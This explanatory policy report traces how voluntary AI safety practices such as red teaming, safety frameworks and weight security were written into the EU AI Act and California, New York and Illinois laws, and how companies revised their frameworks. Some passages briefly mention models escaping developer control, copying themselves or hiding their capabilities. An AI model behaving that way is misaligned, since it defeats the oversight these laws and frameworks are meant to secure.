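# Which Voluntary AI Safety Practices Became Law, and Why

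## Voluntary pledges, binding laws and the steps between them

Most of the safety practices that developers of advanced AI follow began without any law behind them. Before releasing a model, developers try to make it fail or cause harm, which is called red teaming. Many publish a model card, a document that describes the model's uses, tests, results and limits (long versions are often called system cards). Some allow independent evaluation, in which people from outside the company test the model. Some have written a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks the company will assess, the thresholds for those risks, and what it will do when a model reaches them. Developers also protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

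Developers took up these practices between 2019 and 2024, either on their own initiative or through voluntary commitments, which are public promises, often to a government, that no law requires and no regulator enforces as such. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York, Illinois, China and elsewhere have turned some of the practices into legal duties, a step known as codification. Other practices have stayed voluntary, and companies have dropped a few. The requirements also tend to change as a practice's text passes from pledge to bill, law and company document. This wording drift can be large. In 2023, for example, companies promised to publish reports that included the safety evaluations they had run, but the testing provisions of the state laws that followed require only summaries of catastrophic risk assessments.

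California's legislators said openly in the opening findings of their 2025 law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), that they were writing a voluntary practice into law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws and policies, includes their finding that the major developers had already voluntarily made published frameworks "an industry best practice." They added that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. New York's legislature adopted almost the same finding.

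### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had accepted a common set of commitments. The law firm Slaughter and May named them in a commentary on the announcement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the eight commitments, which in shortened form are:

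1. Commit to internal and external red teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, such as biological and cyber threats.
2. Work toward sharing information among companies and governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Spend money on guarding unreleased model weights against hackers and against the company's own insiders.
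4. Give outsiders incentives, such as bounties or prizes, to find and report flaws.
5. Develop and deploy mechanisms, such as watermarks or provenance data, that let users recognise AI-generated audio and visual content.
6. Publicly report what models can do, their limitations, and their appropriate and inappropriate uses.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
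8. Develop and deploy frontier AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges.

Some of the commitments use stronger verbs than others, which makes them easier to check. An outsider can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, as the sixth commitment promises. It is much harder to show that a company has failed to "work toward" sharing information or to "prioritize" research. Slaughter and May raised a related doubt, noting that the companies already red-teamed their models before release and that the pledge left open what the testing would involve and who would do it.

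The pledges were also narrow in scope. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so on the day of the announcement those commitments covered no released model, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies meant the pledges to last only until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The document does not define which regulations would qualify, and it is unclear whether a state law could end a promise made to the federal government. The pledges also do not include a safety framework, an outside audit or protection for employees who report dangers, all of which later entered state law.

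Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. Some signatories kept their promises far more fully than others.

The safety framework became part of the pledges at an international summit in Seoul, where the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The sixteen first signatories included the French company Mistral AI, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. They promised that before the next summit, in France, they would publish a framework focused on severe risks, with thresholds beyond which a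 risk would be intolerable. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also affirm "current best practices", which are the eight commitments the White House had negotiated ten months earlier, in nearly the same words. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations had joined by February 2025.

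Companies kept making pledges after the laws arrived. On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (also called the White House Accord), a set of voluntary commitments on controls, audits and board oversight.

### The compute threshold

Any law aimed at the most capable models has to define them, and the American laws took their definition from an executive order. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes it as building on the companies' voluntary commitments. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one elementary calculation, and the total is a rough measure of the computing power, or compute, used in training. President Donald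 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order is no longer in force, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI texts by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies it as the inspiration for the training thresholds in the state bills. All three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

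Sources disagree about whether any company meets the compute threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the threshold several orders of magnitude above existing training runs, but also estimated that five to eight companies already fell under the law. These claims cannot both be right, because the law imposes duties only on companies that have trained a frontier model or are training one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes the sounder view in its July 2026 comparison of the laws, which treats OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as covered.

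### The European Union's law and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then. All of these providers must document technical information about their models and have a copyright policy. Providers of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can exempt a model above that threshold or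 include one below it, according to METR.

The Act states these duties briefly, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), independent experts drafted the Code and the AI Office published it on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns models with systemic risk. In METR's summary of that chapter, "adequate" protection means defending at least against insiders and non-state outside attackers, and the deadlines for reporting incidents range from two to fifteen days. The chapter also adds items not named in Article 55, including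 a written safety framework and a report to the AI Office before a model goes on the market.

No company has to sign the Code. Under Article 55(2) of the Act, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a formal European technical standard, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. It still has the same duties under the Act, but must work out for itself what "adequate" means.

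### The three state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment, which replaced the original text with one modelled closely on California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Illinois, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

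The three laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "core regulatory template". Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, the statutory counterpart of a model card, when it deploys a frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Only a short list of events counts, such as harm from a catastrophic risk or a loss of control that injures someone, so the term is narrower than the EU's "serious incident". Illinois adds an annual independent audit. An audit checks whether a company followed its stated or required procedures, whereas an evaluation tests the model itself.

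The state entries in the table below come from AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU fine comes from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and the definition of systemic risk from Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

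| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties where there is systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
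| Harm threshold | No figure: a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | As in California | As in California |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General only | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for filings | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for filings |
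| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Start date | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

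The "filings" are disclosure statements that large frontier developers must submit to New York and Illinois to operate there. The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day.

Several of these entries differ from what secondary sources report. SB 53 states no start date, but Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and METR both give 1 January 2026. Some other sources give the wrong date, possibly because they mistake one of the act's deadlines for it, such as 1 January 2027 for the first reports by state agencies. Accounts of the RAISE Act from 2025, including the Brookings article, quote fines of up to $10 million and $30 million from the version before the amendment. Late amendments also cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection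 Committee. For Illinois, some law-firm summaries date the transparency reports to 2028, but the text applies that date only to the framework and the audit.

Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage reach a set threshold and arise from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the threshold next to the three kinds of model behaviour, as if any one of the four were enough. Harm that builds up through many small incidents falls outside the statute's definition, however large the total. The EU's definition has no such limit, and it extends to fundamental rights.

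Preemption is the displacement of state or local rules by a higher level of government. California and Illinois bar their own cities and counties from regulating frontier models in the same field. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, though Congress has so far passed no law on frontier models.

### A five-step scale

Statements that a practice "is now law" can refer to very different things. A scale with five steps separates them:

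1. **No commitment.** No company has promised the practice and no law requires it.
2. **Voluntary commitment.** Companies have promised it publicly, as in the White House and Seoul texts.
3. **Legal duty to disclose what one does.** A company must describe its conduct, but the law does not prescribe the conduct. The California and New York provisions on outside testing are of this kind: a large frontier developer must publish its approach to using third parties and the extent to which they took part in assessing a model. A developer that involved none can comply by reporting so.
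4. **Legal duty to carry out the practice.** The company must do the thing itself. Reporting a critical safety incident to California within 15 days is an example.
5. **Legal duty with outside verification.** Someone independent must check that the company did it, as auditors will check compliance with the framework duties in Illinois from 2028.

Some provisions fall between disclosure and performance. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, so having a framework and following it are both at step 4. The framework must describe ten matters, including how the company secures its unreleased model weights. The statute sets no standard for these, but the company can be fined for departing from what it wrote. These practices count as step 3 because the company chooses what it binds itself to do. A measure that appears only in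 the EU's Code of Practice counts as step 2 because a provider can decline the Code, even when the underlying duty in the Act is at step 4.

The scale measures a law's legal force, not how much it requires. A company legally bound to follow its own framework has little to do if it sets its thresholds high. A duty can also have a trigger so remote that it seldom applies. Under all three state laws, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that injures nobody is not reportable under that heading. Even step 5 has limits. METR points out that the Illinois audit examines whether the developer followed the required processes, and that the auditor need not judge whether the models are safe.

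Weak penalties are another reason a legal duty may have little effect. The penalty clauses in all three state laws apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but they face no fine under those clauses if they don't. For large developers, the fines are small relative to revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue that qualifies a company as large, and a much smaller share for the biggest firms. In the EU, by contrast, a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

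## Safety frameworks: from company policy to statutory duty

In a safety framework, a company promises that if tests show a model can do a particular dangerous thing, it will put particular safeguards in place before going further. Policy researchers call such promises if-then commitments. In 2023 they appealed to people who disagreed about how soon dangerous models would arrive, because a company that thought the danger remote would not have to add safeguards until tests proved it wrong. The evaluation nonprofit METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted the approach that year. In October 2023 a group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton asked the major companies to make if-then commitments until regulation was ready.

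### The first company policies

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and each level had its own rules on security and release. Anthropic promised to test for the next level's capabilities each time it increased a model's effective training compute fourfold, and to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models.

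OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which scored models as low, medium, high or critical risk in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The company would release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if the score was high or lower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 defined "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Its rule for stopping work was looser, because if a model reached one of these levels before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause work or add other protocols.

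Each company wrote its own thresholds, ran its own tests and judged the results. Outsiders could embarrass a company that broke its commitments, or perhaps argue that it had deceived consumers, but no regulator was responsible for checking compliance.

### How a framework works: help with biological weapons

Anthropic's policy is a good example because the company has had to act on it. A model reaches the relevant threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a biological weapon and use it.

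Nobody can test that directly, so Anthropic runs uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had the model with its safeguards removed. The internet-only group scored an average of 25% and the group with the model scored 63%, about two and a half times as much, according to Anthropic's system card.

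This didn't prove that the model had crossed the threshold, because the groups were small and writing a plan is much easier than making a weapon. Anthropic concluded only that it could no longer rule the threshold out, as it had for earlier models, which was enough under its policy to trigger the next level of safeguards. The company added classifiers, smaller models that screen conversations as they happen and block those about making such weapons. It also tightened security around the weights, for example by requiring two people to authorise access and limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

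Much of this depended on Anthropic's own choices, including the threshold, the trial and what result would count as alarming. A company with the same trial result and a higher threshold could have released the model without new safeguards and still followed its framework. Legislators who codify frameworks therefore have to decide how much of that discretion to leave to companies.

### From Seoul to the statutes

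The Seoul commitments of May 2024 extended the practice from a few companies to sixteen, and the European drafters could build on the documents that companies had published. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the third draft of the Code's safety and security section with what leading companies had already published, and collects relevant passages for each measure. That draft had sixteen safety and security commitments, and the final chapter has ten. The Code soon influenced voluntary work in turn. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the Code and only secondarily on the companies' policies.

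California Governor Newsom commissioned a policy study after he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53's findings cite the report. According to CSIS, Anthropic published a transparency proposal during the debates on the main state bills and explicitly offered it as a model for legislation. California settled on ten topics that a framework must cover, and New York and Illinois then adopted the same ten almost word for word.

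### Five points of wording

The table compares the Seoul text in AGORA's archive, the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), section 22757.12 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The first and last of these texts are less than two years apart, but they differ on what a company must do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

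| | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU Code of Practice (2025) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act, final text (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets thresholds? | The company, with input from "trusted actors", including governments where appropriate | The company, which must justify its risk tiers in a document the AI Office receives | The company | The company |
| Must risk stay acceptable? | Yes, below the company's thresholds | Yes, by the company's own criteria | No general duty | No general duty |
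| Must development stop? | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds | Yes, unless the company finds the risk acceptable | No; the company describes how it reviews risk before deployment | As in California |
| Publication | Yes, unless it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information | Full text to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | On the company's website, with permitted redactions | As in California |
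| Updating | Public updates with reasons; no deadline | Assessment at least every 12 months, and sooner if there are grounds for doubt | Yearly review; material changes published with a justification within 30 days | As in California |

The company sets its own thresholds under all four texts, but the texts differ in how much explanation they call for. At Seoul, companies agreed to say how they had decided on their thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable risk. They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a signatory must also estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. SB 53 requires the developer only to describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds".

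The word "threshold" has also changed its meaning. In the Seoul text, it is a limit, the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. In SB 53, it is the point at which a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" and so needs attention. The company's own framework then determines how it responds.

Under Commitment 1 of the Code, the framework's goal is to ensure that systemic risks from the company's models "are acceptable". Measure 1.2 sets out the process. The company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process from the start. It must complete the process at least once before the model goes on the market.

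SB 53 has no equivalent. It requires a company to describe how it approaches "applying mitigations" and then to do what it said it would. CSIS counts risk mitigation among four obligations common to all nine texts it compared, which is right only as a list of topics.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Europe's Code keeps a version of this promise. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories may proceed under Commitment 4 and Measure 4.2 only if they find the risk acceptable. That rule does not bind providers that decline the Code, as METR notes Meta has done, and Article 55 of the AI Act contains no explicit rule about when to stop.

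No American state law now in force or due to take effect contains the Seoul promise. The closest requirement in SB 53 is the fourth of its ten framework topics, under which a company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a frontier model or use it widely in-house. A company could carry out the review, find its safeguards inadequate and still deploy the model, unless its own framework forbade that. The promise therefore has legal force in California only while a company includes it in its framework.

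How much was lost is debatable. No one had the power to enforce the Seoul promise, and each company would judge for itself whether the remaining risk was below a threshold it had chosen. A company determined to release a model could have judged the risk low enough. But the promise gave critics, employees and governments a shared rule to cite against a company, and the state laws did not replace that rule.

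**Publication.** Companies had already promised at Seoul to publish their frameworks, so the states mainly made an existing promise enforceable. A large frontier developer now breaks the law if it publishes no framework. It may redact trade secrets and material that bears on security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Code gives the regulator more than the state laws do, since the AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation. Public disclosure is narrower, and METR notes that the public gets a summary only if and insofar as one is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

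The Seoul text already committed companies to publicly explain changes to their safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 added a deadline. The Code goes further than either by requiring the framework to remain at least "state-of-the-art". Each assessment under Measure 1.3 must also list any instances in which the company failed to follow its framework, with the reasons, and include a plan to correct the failures if they could recur. SB 53 does not require such a list, but it does require developers to review their frameworks yearly and revise them "as appropriate".

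### How SB 53 makes a company's own words binding

Through several provisions, SB 53 lets a company choose its own standards and methods, including how it tests its models, and then requires the company to follow them (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

Suppose a company promises in its framework to run an uplift trial on biological weapons before every major release, and to add classifiers if the score passes a stated level. The company is late with a new model and releases it without the trial.

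A large frontier developer that skips a trial promised in its framework breaks section 22757.12(a), which requires it to "comply with" the framework as well as write and publish it. For each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessments it conducted under the framework, their results, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. If the report omits the trial, readers can spot the gap by comparing the two documents. If the report claims that the trial took place, the developer has made a false statement about its compliance, which section 22757.12(e) separately forbids.

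California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, so a member of the public who notices a missing trial can complain but cannot sue under this section.

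The act excuses a false statement that the company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This excuse covers only statements, so a company that sincerely but wrongly believed it was following its framework has still broken the duty to comply, although a court might treat the breach as less severe. The act's definitions also give no rule for counting violations. In the example, the Attorney General could allege one violation for the missing trial and another for the false report. The courts would have to decide whether each day or each model counts as a further violation.

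Before 2026, a company that broke an ambitious promise in its framework mainly risked its reputation. Under SB 53, a company that writes "we will run an uplift trial before every release" can be fined if it skips one, while a company that writes "we may consider uplift trials where appropriate" faces almost no such risk. The law thus makes specific promises enforceable but also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. Companies have since revised their frameworks, and some of the changes may reflect this incentive.

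### Whether the law sets a minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made the main objection in its late 2025 paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The group called the law a good first step for transparency but said it did not require a company's commitments to be good enough. It argued that a big AI company could write in effect that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks".

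Taken literally, that example would probably not comply with the act, which defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A statement that the company does nothing is not such a protocol. It would also fail to describe how the company approaches the ten topics, and the penalty clause covers a developer that does not publish a "compliant document". METR similarly reads the Illinois law, which has almost the same wording, as requiring developers to carry out the assessments their frameworks call for, because their transparency reports must disclose those assessments and the results.

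A slightly cleverer company, though, could comply with a weak framework. It could set its biological threshold at a model able to direct the whole production of a weapon without a human expert, test for that with a short written quiz, and name as its safeguard a line in the terms of use that forbids making weapons. Such a framework could address every required topic and leave the Attorney General little to enforce. Critics are right that SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for what the company does about them.

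The text of SB 53 also supports two other parts of the criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under the statute to reduce it, though the company's own framework may create one. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours, but this rule does not require it to fix the problem.

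The group also objects that a company can discard a commitment by publishing a new policy. The 30-day rule permits this, and the act sets no test for whether the justification is adequate. Even after changing its framework, a company could still face a penalty for having broken the old version, but it can lawfully drop an inconvenient commitment before breaking it.

### The case for a law that gathers evidence

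Defenders of SB 53 concede much of this but answer that the law has a different purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), makes their case most fully. It describes an evidence dilemma in which AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong measures, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to learn. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the law lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies some power to check it. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee took the same view of the bill, calling it a "very light-touch approach".

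The argument is strong against detailed technical standards. Nobody knows exactly what score on the uplift trial's two-day planning exercise corresponds to a real danger, and a statute that set a threshold in 2025 would probably have set the wrong one. Published frameworks let outsiders compare how different companies handle the same uncertainty.

The California legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law's operative sections standardise only the topics that companies report on, not how they measure them. If one company measures uplift against the internet, another uses a quiz and a third relies on expert opinion, a legislator who reads all three reports will learn what each company thinks of its own model but little about which model is most dangerous. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat how detailed frameworks need to be as a question that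 California still has to settle as it implements the law.

The law is also weaker on the "verify" half of the slogan. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes the California report, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent checks on companies' claims. California's legislators removed an audit requirement before passing the bill, and of the three states only Illinois has adopted one. Scott Singer, the lead writer of *Trust but Verify*, which defends the law, was also a lead writer of the California report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report, co-wrote the later paper. They know the reasoning behind the law better than almost anyone, but they are assessing their own design. *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

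### How New York's law differs

Americans for Responsible Innovation held up New York's RAISE Act as the better model, but the text it praised is no longer the law. The legislature passed that version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in June 2025, and it did set a minimum standard. A large developer had to write a protocol with "reasonable protections and procedures" that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, put appropriate safeguards in place, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. On request, it had to show the state the protocol with only legally required redactions. Above all, it could not deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

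New York's ban was the closest any state came to writing the Seoul promise into law. It covered only deployment, not development, but it replaced the company's own judgement with a standard a court could apply. California's vetoed SB 1047 had contained a similar ban. The March 2026 amendment repealed the New York ban.

The evidence dilemma is a weaker reason for dropping this ban than for avoiding technical standards. A duty to avoid unreasonable risk does not specify a test or a required score, and courts can adjust what counts as reasonable as knowledge improves, as they do for other dangerous products. But frontier AI has few settled practices for a court to consult. A developer could not have been sure beforehand whether its safeguards were good enough, and a wrong judgment could have cost it up to $10 million for a first violation. The developers least sure of their safeguards would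 have had the most reason to delay a release, which supporters of the ban would see as an advantage.

The amendment made some parts of the law stricter. The June text counted a harm only if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage, and the final text lowers the threshold for deaths and injuries to more than 50 people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the final text also drops a demanding test of causation. Under the earlier version, when another person used a model to do harm, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it and the person's conduct was a foreseeable, "probable consequence" of those activities. The final law uses California's broader wording, which requires only that the model would materially contribute to the harm.

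New York's framework provisions still differ from California's in two ways. New York requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the ten topics, while California requires one that describes how the developer "approaches" them. METR interprets this as requiring fuller documents. The phrase "in detail" should help prevent evasive drafting, since a company that writes only that it "may consider uplift trials where appropriate" has hardly described anything in detail, but it does not stop a company from describing weak safeguards at length.

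New York also lets an office in its Department of Financial Services adopt regulations to implement the act and consider further reporting and publication requirements, including one that companies send it their frameworks. The office could, for instance, specify what "in detail" means for a biological threshold, which would make companies' documents easier to compare. This partly answers the complaint that SB 53 cannot keep up with the technology, because in California the legislature itself would have to change the content of the duty. But the office's power is over information, and would be hard to stretch into a power to set how safe a model must be. Illinois, which legislated last, kept California's "approaches" and left out "in detail".

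## How companies changed their safety frameworks once regulators could enforce them

SB 53 makes a company's own promises binding, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Several developers weakened their frameworks in 2025 and 2026, but most of the weakening that outsiders have documented came before Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025. The clearest change afterwards was that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents for regulators and kept their older policies as voluntary ones.

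### Revisions before the law

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its first Preparedness Framework, including the rule against releasing a model above medium risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), it stopped testing models for persuasion, a category in which its recent models had already reached medium risk, and stopped distinguishing low from medium risk. OpenAI's new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. Under another new clause, OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if another lab had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

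OpenAI's revision improved its framework in some ways, such as by adding categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, welcomed the clearer structure and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it said the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

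xAI and Google DeepMind also revised their frameworks in 2025, in August and September. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the old and new texts and found firm promises turning into options.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, on telling law enforcement about a threat | would notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
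| xAI, on outside testers | would have them test its safeguards | "may" show them unredacted publications |
| Google DeepMind, on its written safety arguments | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, on AI that speeds up AI research | "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate | faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, on who reviews decisions | three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |

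xAI also removed the specific capability thresholds from its February draft. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it weigh how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Meta's framework had a similar idea built in, since its threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model offers the same help, Meta's model does not cross the line.

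### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at or with the French nonprofit SaferAI, also scored the frameworks of twelve companies. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and gave a lower score when a company said it "may" do something than when it said it will. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

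Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 16%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision among the twelve companies for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without inventing new methods.

The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company with careful habits and a short framework scores badly, while one that sets its thresholds too high can score well. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. The results still matter for SB 53 because the Attorney General can enforce only what a company has written, and most of the twelve used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the decision to pause development.

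The study's scores cannot show whether frameworks got better or worse after SB 53 took effect. Revisions lowered xAI's and Google DeepMind's scores on several criteria, but both companies made them before the law was signed. For Anthropic, the researchers scored version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and not the February 2026 rewrite. They also did not score the separate document Anthropic wrote for SB 53, because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive.

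### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, to serve as its framework under the law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensifies.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic openly abandoned its best-known commitment, which was to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. But it moved security strong enough to stop theft by a hostile state to the industry recommendations, about which it writes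 that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

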